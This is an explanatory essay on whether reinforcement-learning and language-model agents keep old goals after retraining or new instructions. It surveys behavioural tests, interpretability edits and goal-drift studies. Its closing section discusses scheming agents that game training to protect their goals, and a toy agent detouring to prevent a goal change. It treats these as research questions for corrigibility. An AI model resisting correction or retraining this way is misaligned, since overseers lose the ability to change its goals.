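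Something similar may happen in Atari games. Machado and colleagues report that agents there tend to do better when they occasionally act at random than when they always act greedily. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for such experiments, finds that sticky actions usually lower scores but seemed to help the agent Rainbow in Space Invaders. So if a retrained agent scores zero without noise, it is worth testing with a little noise before concluding that it has learned nothing about the new goal.

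### An agent can pass by reflex

Agent C passes every version of the noise test, but it may have learned only to step left. In that case it is acting from habit, and would still walk to cell 0 if the designer moved a visible coin back to cell 10. Noise would not reveal this, because stepping left is the right response everywhere while the goal is in cell 0. To detect the habit, the experimenter has to move the goal again or make it worthless.

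Zhang and colleagues produced a more complicated agent of this kind by training it on 1,000 mazes with randomly assigned rewards, so that an object could be good in one maze and bad in another. The agent could do well only by memorizing which objects to collect in each maze. It still reached the right objects both with sticky actions and from random starting positions. In new mazes, agents trained like this scored about −0.1, because they had not memorized which objects to collect there.

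Visits to the old goal are therefore more informative than successful trips to the new one. If a retrained agent repeatedly heads for cell 10 after a disturbance, and agents trained only on cell 0 seldom do, the first training has left a preference that did not show in undisturbed episodes. If the retrained agent always returns to cell 0, it can correct its course from the cells the noise pushed it into, but it may still go the wrong way in cells farther out.

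## Can the goal be found and changed inside the network?

Agent C steps left in every cell of the corridor. It may be stepping towards a target stored in its network, or it may only have learned to step left. Noise can't distinguish these possibilities, but looking inside the network might. If some number in the network changes with the target's position, and changing that number sends the agent to the corresponding position, we have stronger evidence of a goal than successful runs can give.

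Suppose the first network contains a unit with output $g$, and the agent in cell $x$ steps right if $g > x$ and left otherwise. While $g$ is 0, the agent walks to cell 0 from anywhere. If the experimenter sets $g$ to 3, the agent walks to cell 3 from either side, then shuttles between cells 2 and 3 because it cannot stand still. In the second network, the agent steps left when a unit's output $u$ is positive and right when it is negative. Changing $u$ can reverse the agent's direction, but no single value sends it to cell 3 from both sides.

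### Probes, edits and transplants

A real network has no unit labelled "target", so researchers have to search for the goal in its activations, the outputs of its units for a given observation. One tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a quantity, such as the goal's position, from the activations of a frozen network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it.

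Probes also need a baseline, such as a probe trained on the agent's raw observation. If the corridor agent can see the coin, this baseline can identify the coin's cell every time. A probe trained on the activations can't do better, so its success is weak evidence of what the network has done with the information.

Activation editing tests whether the agent uses the information. The experimenter changes some activations while the network is running, keeps the weights fixed, and watches what the agent does.

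A weight transplant changes the network itself. The experimenter trains a copy of the agent on a new reward, finds the $K$ weights that changed most, and copies only those into the original:

$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{\text{new}} & \text{if weight } i \text{ is one of the } K \text{ that changed most} \\ \theta_i^{\text{old}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a small $K$ is enough to carry over the new behaviour, the difference between pursuing the two goals lies in a small part of the network.

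### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the upper right corner. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights.

Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. They could predict whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square. The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther away in a straight line, even after they allowed for the walking distance, which is all that should matter to an ideal agent. They concluded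 that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven with positive values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

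They also replaced eleven randomly chosen channels as a control. The table shows the average change in the mouse's action probabilities across whole mazes.

| Channels replaced | From a maze with cheese in the same place | From a maze with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only when the cheese-tracking channels were replaced. But replacing them had some effect even when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry other information too.

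The most striking edit changed a single activation out of 32,768. When Mini and colleagues set one point in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how reliably this worked, they took the probability of each correct action on the direct path to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

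where $n$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 across all possible targets for the single edit, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures are less impressive than they look. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 per cent, though it could still arrive after a detour.

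Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The edits were also less effective for targets far from the path to the upper right corner. The mouse still tended to head for the place where it had found cheese in training, which worked against the edits.

### Does the edit change the goal or the mouse's view of the maze?

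The team's original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), describes another kind of edit. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. For example, if two activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). They computed it once, with the mouse at its starting point, then subtracted it from the activations at every step. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations alone.

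Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. This makes sense if subtracting it stops the network from detecting the cheese, since a second signal would add nothing when the network already detects it. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese, although in a few it did not.

A commenter on the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Turner and colleagues replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler operations, and that a signal which attracts the mouse to wherever the cheese seems to be is one of them. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the difference between motivation and belief matters when a goal changes. Making a corridor agent act as if the coin were in cell 0 is different from making it pursue something other than coins. The mouse has no memory,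 so its network recalculates the target at every step, using weights that determine what counts as a target. The activations can show where that target is at a given moment.

An edit aimed at the corner is more relevant to the problem of an old goal. Mini and colleagues made a second vector from the difference between a maze with a path to the extreme upper right and the same maze without one. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, so they had not found a way to remove the old goal.

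### Is there a general setting for the goal?

If a network had a part like $g$ in the corridor, a designer could give the agent a new goal without retraining it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing this with advanced AI systems. The designer would find the system's internal concept of what it should pursue and the process it uses to search for ways of reaching its goals, then connect the two. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. The method assumes that the system has a suitable concept and a search process that works for many goals, and the designer still has to choose the right target.

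In the comments, others doubted that trained systems would search in such a general way. A chess program relies on shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win, and these would be little use if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that some shortcuts serve many goals. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination.

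Bush's *Searching for Goals* looked for such a setting in a small agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Its network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, with about 5 million weights and access to a record of past observations. Bush trained it with PPO for a billion steps.

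Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well. What the agent could see and what it was carrying often made the best next action obvious. Bush then tried to steer the agent by editing its activations along the directions the probes had found, but the agent did not adopt other goals.

Transplanting weights worked much better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalizing changes to the weights. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the most-changed weights (0.01 to 1 per cent of the network) into the original agent was enough to match the retrained copy's performance on the new reward. With 1 per cent of the weights transplanted, Bush's example agents hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water.

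Bush nevertheless doubts that these weights act as a general setting for the agent's goal. Each transplant seemed to use weights tied to one particular goal, and may only have strengthened a reaction the agent already had, such as a tendency to mine coal when it sees some. All the new rewards were for things the agent could plausibly have learned to do in the original game. The results don't show how to give it an arbitrary new goal, and Bush found no sign that the transplants redirected long-term planning.

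A transplant can succeed even if no weight in the network represents the goal. Suppose an agent in the corridor has a separate weight for each of cells 1 to 9 that determines which way it steps, and all nine make it step right. Retraining it to reach cell 0 from everywhere changes all nine weights, and retraining it to reach cell 3 changes the six for cells 4 to 9. Transplanting either set of weights carries over the new behaviour perfectly, but the agent contains no number that stands for its destination. If an agent had a weight that set $g$, only that weight would need to change, and the experimenter could then send the agent to cell 7 without training it for that goal.

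The small number of weights in Bush's transplants is also partly a result of the method, which penalizes changes to the weights during training. Without that penalty, ordinary retraining might spread the same new behaviour across many more weights.

### One set of channels for several targets

The mouse had one kind of object to find. In 2026, researchers at the University of Cape Town extended the work to Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three keys and then a gem. The locks force it to take the keys in the order blue, green, red. The researchers used a smaller network than the one that controlled the mouse and trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps.

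They then tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a key or the gem in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. Like the agent in Keys and Chests that collected keys it couldn't use, it kept a priority it had learned in training after the reason for it no longer applied.

The same channels in the network responded to all four objects, in very similar patterns but at different levels. The researchers therefore tried adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in one layer made the agent take the green key first in 94 per cent of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 per cent. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75 per cent of runs. The agent could still find its way through the maze, but the researchers could not easily predict which number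 would lead to which key.

Their explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. In one episode, a channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Raising all the activations may therefore make an early stage of the game resemble a later one, when the blue key is gone. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

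The researchers tested this more directly by setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When the researchers moved the objects around, it still avoided those three arms, whatever was in them. The edit therefore controls which places attract the agent without changing which objects it prefers.

The researchers warn that the added numbers push the network into states that do not occur in normal play, so these edits may redirect the agent through a mechanism it does not normally use. They trust the zeroing experiments more because zero is within the normal range. Most of their results also come from one stage of one agent's training.

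### An edit can work by a route the agent never uses

Setting $g$ to a value it never normally takes can mislead the experimenter, as a version of agent C shows. Suppose $g$ now tracks the position of a visible coin, so it is always between 0 and 10, but the only part of the network that responds to $g$ is a unit that outputs $\max(0, g - 12)$ and pushes the agent to the right. No coin can activate that unit, so the agent steps left wherever the coin is. If the experimenter sets $g$ to 20, the agent walks right to cell 10, and $g$ appears to control its goal. But setting $g$ to 10, the value produced by a coin in cell 10, has no effect.

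*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common editing methods often produce unnatural activations, which can be harmless or can activate hidden pathways of this kind. Even if each activation stays within its normal range, the combination can be unnatural. Suppose the natural activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same could happen when an experimenter replaces eleven of the mouse's channels or sets part of the Heist network to zero.

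It is hard to measure how often this misleads researchers, because they seldom know which pathway an edit has used. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in language models. These pathways were inactive on all the normal test sentences, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see whether an edit had depended on them. In one task, the edits had to make a model choose "he" or "she" as if a sentence had been about someone else. A popular method that searches for effective edits found the planted pathways. For the three more detectable kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successful edits relied mainly on them.

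Measuring how far an edited activation was from its nearest natural neighbours did worse than chance at identifying these cases. A better test was to repeat the edit while keeping each later unit within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally. If the effect disappears, the edit relied on abnormal activity. This test worked well when individual units went out of range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unnatural.

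Liu and Chen found that such abnormal activity accounted for at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits in unmodified versions of two older model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. In a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, it accounted for about 30 per cent of successes in one task when they kept the search from using the most obvious route. The danger depends on the model and on how the experimenter finds the edit. Nobody has measured how often this activity accounts for successful edits in the mouse or the Heist agent.

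### A failed probe does not show that there is no goal

A probe can also miss information that the network has. Suppose two units in the corridor network output (0, 0) or (1, 1) when the target is cell 10, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when it is cell 0. A linear probe can classify at most three of these four patterns correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a similar difference in a language model navigating grids. In 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified the contents of 39.1 per cent of cells from the model's activations, and a nonlinear probe identified 75.7 per cent. The nonlinear probe also located the goal approximately, but editing one layer at a time did not redirect the model. Its choices changed only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, at certain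 points in the text.

This makes Bush's negative result less conclusive. Bush used linear probes, which could have missed a goal that the network represents nonlinearly. Matching the baseline doesn't rule out an internal goal either, because probing even the corridor agent that steps towards $g$ would not beat a baseline probe that can see the coin. The failed steering is more informative, but it tested only the directions the linear probes had found.

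Disabling part of a network can be inconclusive too, if another part does the same job. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that was writing programs from a list of tasks. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier text, whose outputs represented the next task. When they copied those outputs into the model as it wrote a program in another language, it usually carried out the same task with different code. Yet the model still did most of its tasks when they stopped the 122 heads from reading the instructions, and its performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads. If an experimenter removes the apparent source of an old goal and the agent still pursues that goal, a duplicate elsewhere in the network may be responsible.

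### Comparing a network before and after the goal moves

None of these experiments followed the internal representation of an old goal while an agent learned a new one. An earlier project on LessWrong took a first step toward this by training a small agent in a 4-by-4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. Picking up the purple key earned a reward of nearly 1, and any other key earned 0.1. After 15 rounds of training, the high reward moved to the blue key, and it continued to alternate between the two.

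At first the agent couldn't learn either goal within a single phase, but it eventually averaged 0.9 to 0.95 on the current goal by the end of most phases. The author saved a copy of the policy network at each switch and took the quick changes as a sign that the network might contain a separate component for the goal. The author planned to find that component and move it from one copy to another, but the published account ends before that comparison. An agent could also switch quickly by keeping its navigation skills and adjusting a few reactions to colour. Because the goal changed so often, training may also have favoured networks that switch easily, and an agent trained on one goal for a long time might not.

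For a fuller comparison, the experimenter would save copies of the network before the change and throughout retraining, and test them all in the same situations, with the old and new goals in different places. The experimenter would also need agents trained only on the new goal, as in the behavioural tests, and agents that continue training on the old goal, to show how much the network changes when the goal stays the same. Each copy would need new probes as well as the original ones, because if a probe fitted before the change fails afterwards, the old goal may have disappeared, or the network may now represent it differently.

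Agent B learned to step left in cells 1 to 5 but still steps right in cells 6 to 9. If it has a separate weight for each cell, a comparison with the old network finds five changed weights. Copying them into the old agent reproduces B exactly, including its walk from cell 8 to cell 10. The old goal survives in the four weights that did not change, so looking only at the changed weights would miss it.

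The experimenter therefore also has to edit unchanged parts of the retrained network, using values that occur naturally in the agents trained only on the new goal, and repeat the conflict test after each edit. If an edit reduces visits to the old goal to the rate seen in those agents, and the retrained agent still reaches the new goal as reliably as before, the edited part was probably helping to maintain the old preference. If the agent gets worse at reaching both goals, the edit may only have damaged its ability to navigate.

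## Do agents that are told their goal switch when they are told a new one?

If the goal is an input to the network, a designer doesn't have to search the trained network for it. Researchers call such a policy goal-conditioned and write it $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of each action given the observation and the goal. The agent's value estimates, $Q(s,a,g)$, also depend on the goal. As *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, any state can serve as a goal, so the designer doesn't need to write a separate reward for each one.

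Suppose the corridor agent in cell $x$ also observes $g$, the number of the goal cell, and steps right if $g > x$ and left if $g < x$. When the designer changes $g$ from 10 to 0, the agent turns around on its next step. Its weights don't have to change, and it has no outdated values to unlearn, because its estimates for goal 10 are still correct for that goal.

As with the visible coin, using $g$ increases the agent's reward only if the goal varies in training. If $g$ is 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, an agent that always goes right averages only 0.328, so training favours policies that respond to $g$.

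### Goals outside the trained range

Training an agent on several goals may not teach it to use the goal it is given. Suppose $g$ varies from 6 to 10 during training and every episode starts in cell 5. An agent that always steps right reaches each of these goals by the shortest route without using $g$. If the designer then sets $g$ to 0, the agent still walks to cell 10.

*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents on goals throughout a workspace after training them on goals in only one quadrant. These agents did worse than agents trained on goals from the whole workspace, but the drop was smaller for a method with built-in rotational symmetry, which treats rotated versions of a problem as the same. Similarly, a corridor agent that treated left and right as mirror images could learn to reach cell 0 by practising only on cell 10.

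Relabelling failed runs as successes also lets agents practise more goals. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the range of goals this adds depends on how widely the runs' end points are spread. If every run ends in cells 6 to 10, relabelling adds no practice at reaching cell 0.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) also reports a test of whether remembering an old goal hurts an agent's performance on a new one. The researchers changed the goal partway through 500 games and scored only the 900 steps after the change. They compared the agent's scores when it could remember the earlier part of the episode with its scores when they reset its memory at the change. The scores were almost identical, so remembering the old task did little harm.

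The agent could not handle every new goal this way. On a set of harder, hand-made tasks, it earned at least 39 per cent of the best possible reward with its weights unchanged, and at least 77 per cent after another 100 million steps of training.

### A memory full of the old task

Some agents are not told the goal and must infer it from a record of recent rewards. Their weights stay fixed, but their behaviour changes as the record grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes "context inertia", in which a long record outweighs new evidence, so the agent observes the new rewards but is slow to change its behaviour.

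Suppose an agent in a corridor keeps going to cell 10 as long as at least half of the visits it remembers earned a reward. After 20 rewarded visits, the goal moves to cell 0. The agent makes 21 unrewarded visits to cell 10 before it tries cell 0. If it remembered only its last five visits, it would make three. If the designer cleared its memory when the goal moved, it would make at most one.

Designers can also include goal changes in the training. *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (2026) uses a maze with two possible goals and changes the correct one once per episode, so an agent has to learn to switch.

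### When the goal is written in text

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as an instruction in its context, the text the model reads before each action. The context also includes messages, tool results and the agent's own earlier actions. DeepMind's agent stopped receiving the old goal as soon as the new one replaced it, but a language model's context may still contain the old instruction after the goal changes, along with a long record of the agent following it.

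Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. In one experiment, the researchers gave the agent the main goal of reducing emissions but instructed it to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size, then buy low-emission stocks and sell its high-emission ones.

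The drift score for purchases compares the tested agent with one that pursued the main goal from the start. If the comparison agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. A separate score measures failure to sell the old stocks.

All four models drifted to some extent, and more so after longer first phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases was zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell between the two. The models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

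To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were continuing a pattern in their context, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

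### Taking over another model's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and the goals reversed. The agent reduced emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then had to recognize that it was time to maximize profits, which it did for ten more steps. In another version, GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and the next ten steps, then a newer model took over its history and portfolio for another ten.

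The researchers also tested a more direct change of goal. After a model had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, they rewrote its original instruction to tell it to minimize emissions. This removed the old instruction but kept the record of the model following it.

| Model | After its own 32-step first phase | Taking over after a 16-step phase | Taking over after a 32-step phase | Instruction rewritten |
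|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Low drift | Recovers | Recovers | Switches |
| GPT-5-mini | Low drift | Some drift | Some drift | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Low drift | Recovers | Some drift | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Low drift | Some drift | Some drift | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Notable drift | Some drift | Some drift | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Notable drift | Some drift | Some drift | Keeps the old goal |
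| Qwen3-235B | Notable drift | Some drift | Some drift | Keeps the old goal |

"Recovers" means the model consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. In the takeover tests, most of the other models recognized the new goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, even though their instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

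Of these tests, rewriting the instruction is the most similar to moving the reward in the corridor. But Menon and colleagues also sent messages that argued against whichever goal was current, so after the change the messages favoured the old goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have kept the old goal partly because of these messages, not only because of the history.

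The results also depended on the task. When the models ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini in the goal-switching test.

### When users change their minds

More recent studies test changes of goal in ordinary requests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turns standard test problems into conversations in which the user adds details, revises them or switches to a related task. Each conversation ends with the original problem, so that problem's usual answer key still applies. After six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent.

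Models did worst when the user switched tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent after two revisions but 87.5 per cent after two switches. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 96 per cent of the time after two revisions and 82 per cent after two switches. Some of the errors therefore came from losing track of the goal.

Agents can also adapt quickly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents 60 per cent of the way through a task. Six models made most of their progress within about ten actions. When the interruption corrected the original request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half the tasks within about 15 actions. Most models completed almost none without the correction, so success depended on using the new information.

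Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested whether conversation length alone could explain such failures. They compared conversations in which users repeatedly replaced or withdrew requests with equally long ones in which the request never changed. The average score was 0.469 when the request changed and 0.734 when it didn't, which was close to the 0.778 for a single complete request. All eight models in their main test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, did worse when the request changed.

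An agent can score lower without having followed the old request. In some tool-use tasks, agents accepted the new value but put it in the wrong place.

### Clearing the context as a test

The retrained corridor agent keeps its old goal in weights that retraining did not change. A language-model agent's weights do not change when it gets a new instruction, but its context still contains the old task. We can test whether the context is responsible by giving the same model the new goal in a fresh context. If the model then pursues the new goal, the old context was causing it to pursue the old one. If it still pursues the old goal, the cause is more likely to be in its weights or the situation.

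Restating the new goal without clearing the context is a weaker test. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the exact final request at the end of the conversation, which raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549. In a fresh context containing only that request, the model scored 0.778, so restating the request closed less than half of the gap.

The experimenter has to keep the situation the same when clearing the context. In the stock-trading task, the fresh agent should start with the old portfolio, because otherwise it has nothing to sell and the task becomes easier.

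Clearing the context can also remove useful knowledge. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tested this in a maze that stayed the same. An agent that kept its memory reached 26.6 goals in the last 500 steps, compared with 22.2 when the researchers wiped its memory at every attempt. An agent that fails after its context is cleared may have forgotten the layout rather than kept its old goal, so the experimenter should restore neutral facts about the environment.

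Context and training can also act together. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 tasks, while comments in the code argued against it. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task when it favoured speed over a security check, but rarely broke it when it favoured security. The comments and the growing context contributed to the drift, but the difference suggests that the model also had a preference for security from training, which clearing the context would not remove. Brown and Young found similar preferences after an earlier training stage.

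### Inertia and deliberate protection

An agent can keep pursuing an old goal through inertia, without trying to protect it, because its weights or context still produce the old behaviour. Deliberate protection requires much more. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes an agent that understands it is being trained, cares about what happens after the current episode, and earns high reward so that training will leave its goal alone. Carlsmith doubts that this would reliably work. He compares the agent to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years to earn money to give away, while a machine adjusts their brain to make them better at stacking. The altruist may end up caring about bricks instead. To distinguish protection from inertia, an experimenter could vary whether the agent expects its behaviour to lead to retraining. Inertia should produce the same behaviour either way,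 but an agent protecting its goal might pursue the new goal when it expects retraining and the old one when it does not. It might also make sacrifices to prevent the change.

Corrigibility research is about how to design agents that accept changes to their goals. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would always be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive updates sent through approved channels. The possibility of an update then gives the agent no reason to act differently.

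Suppose the corridor agent pursues cell 10 and knows that, with probability $p$, the designer will change its goal before it arrives. Entering cell 4 prevents the change. Judged by the old goal, going straight to cell 10 has an expected return of $0.656(1-p)$, while visiting cell 4 first takes seven steps and returns 0.531. The detour is better if $p$ is greater than 0.19. Going straight would be better if the goal were certain to survive, so the agent takes the detour only to prevent the change, and this goal is therefore not corrigible.

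Hudson's remedy lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, but rewards each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. If the agent accepts updates, going right is then worth 0.656 plus the bonus and the detour is worth 0.531 plus the bonus, so the agent does best by going right and accepting the update. However, the method does not discourage the agent from preventing an update when doing so doesn't reduce its reward. If cell 6 blocked the change, for example, the agent would enter it anyway on its way to cell 10.

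Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee that an update will work. An agent with no incentive to resist a change may still walk to cell 10 afterwards, because retraining did not alter the weights that produce that behavior.
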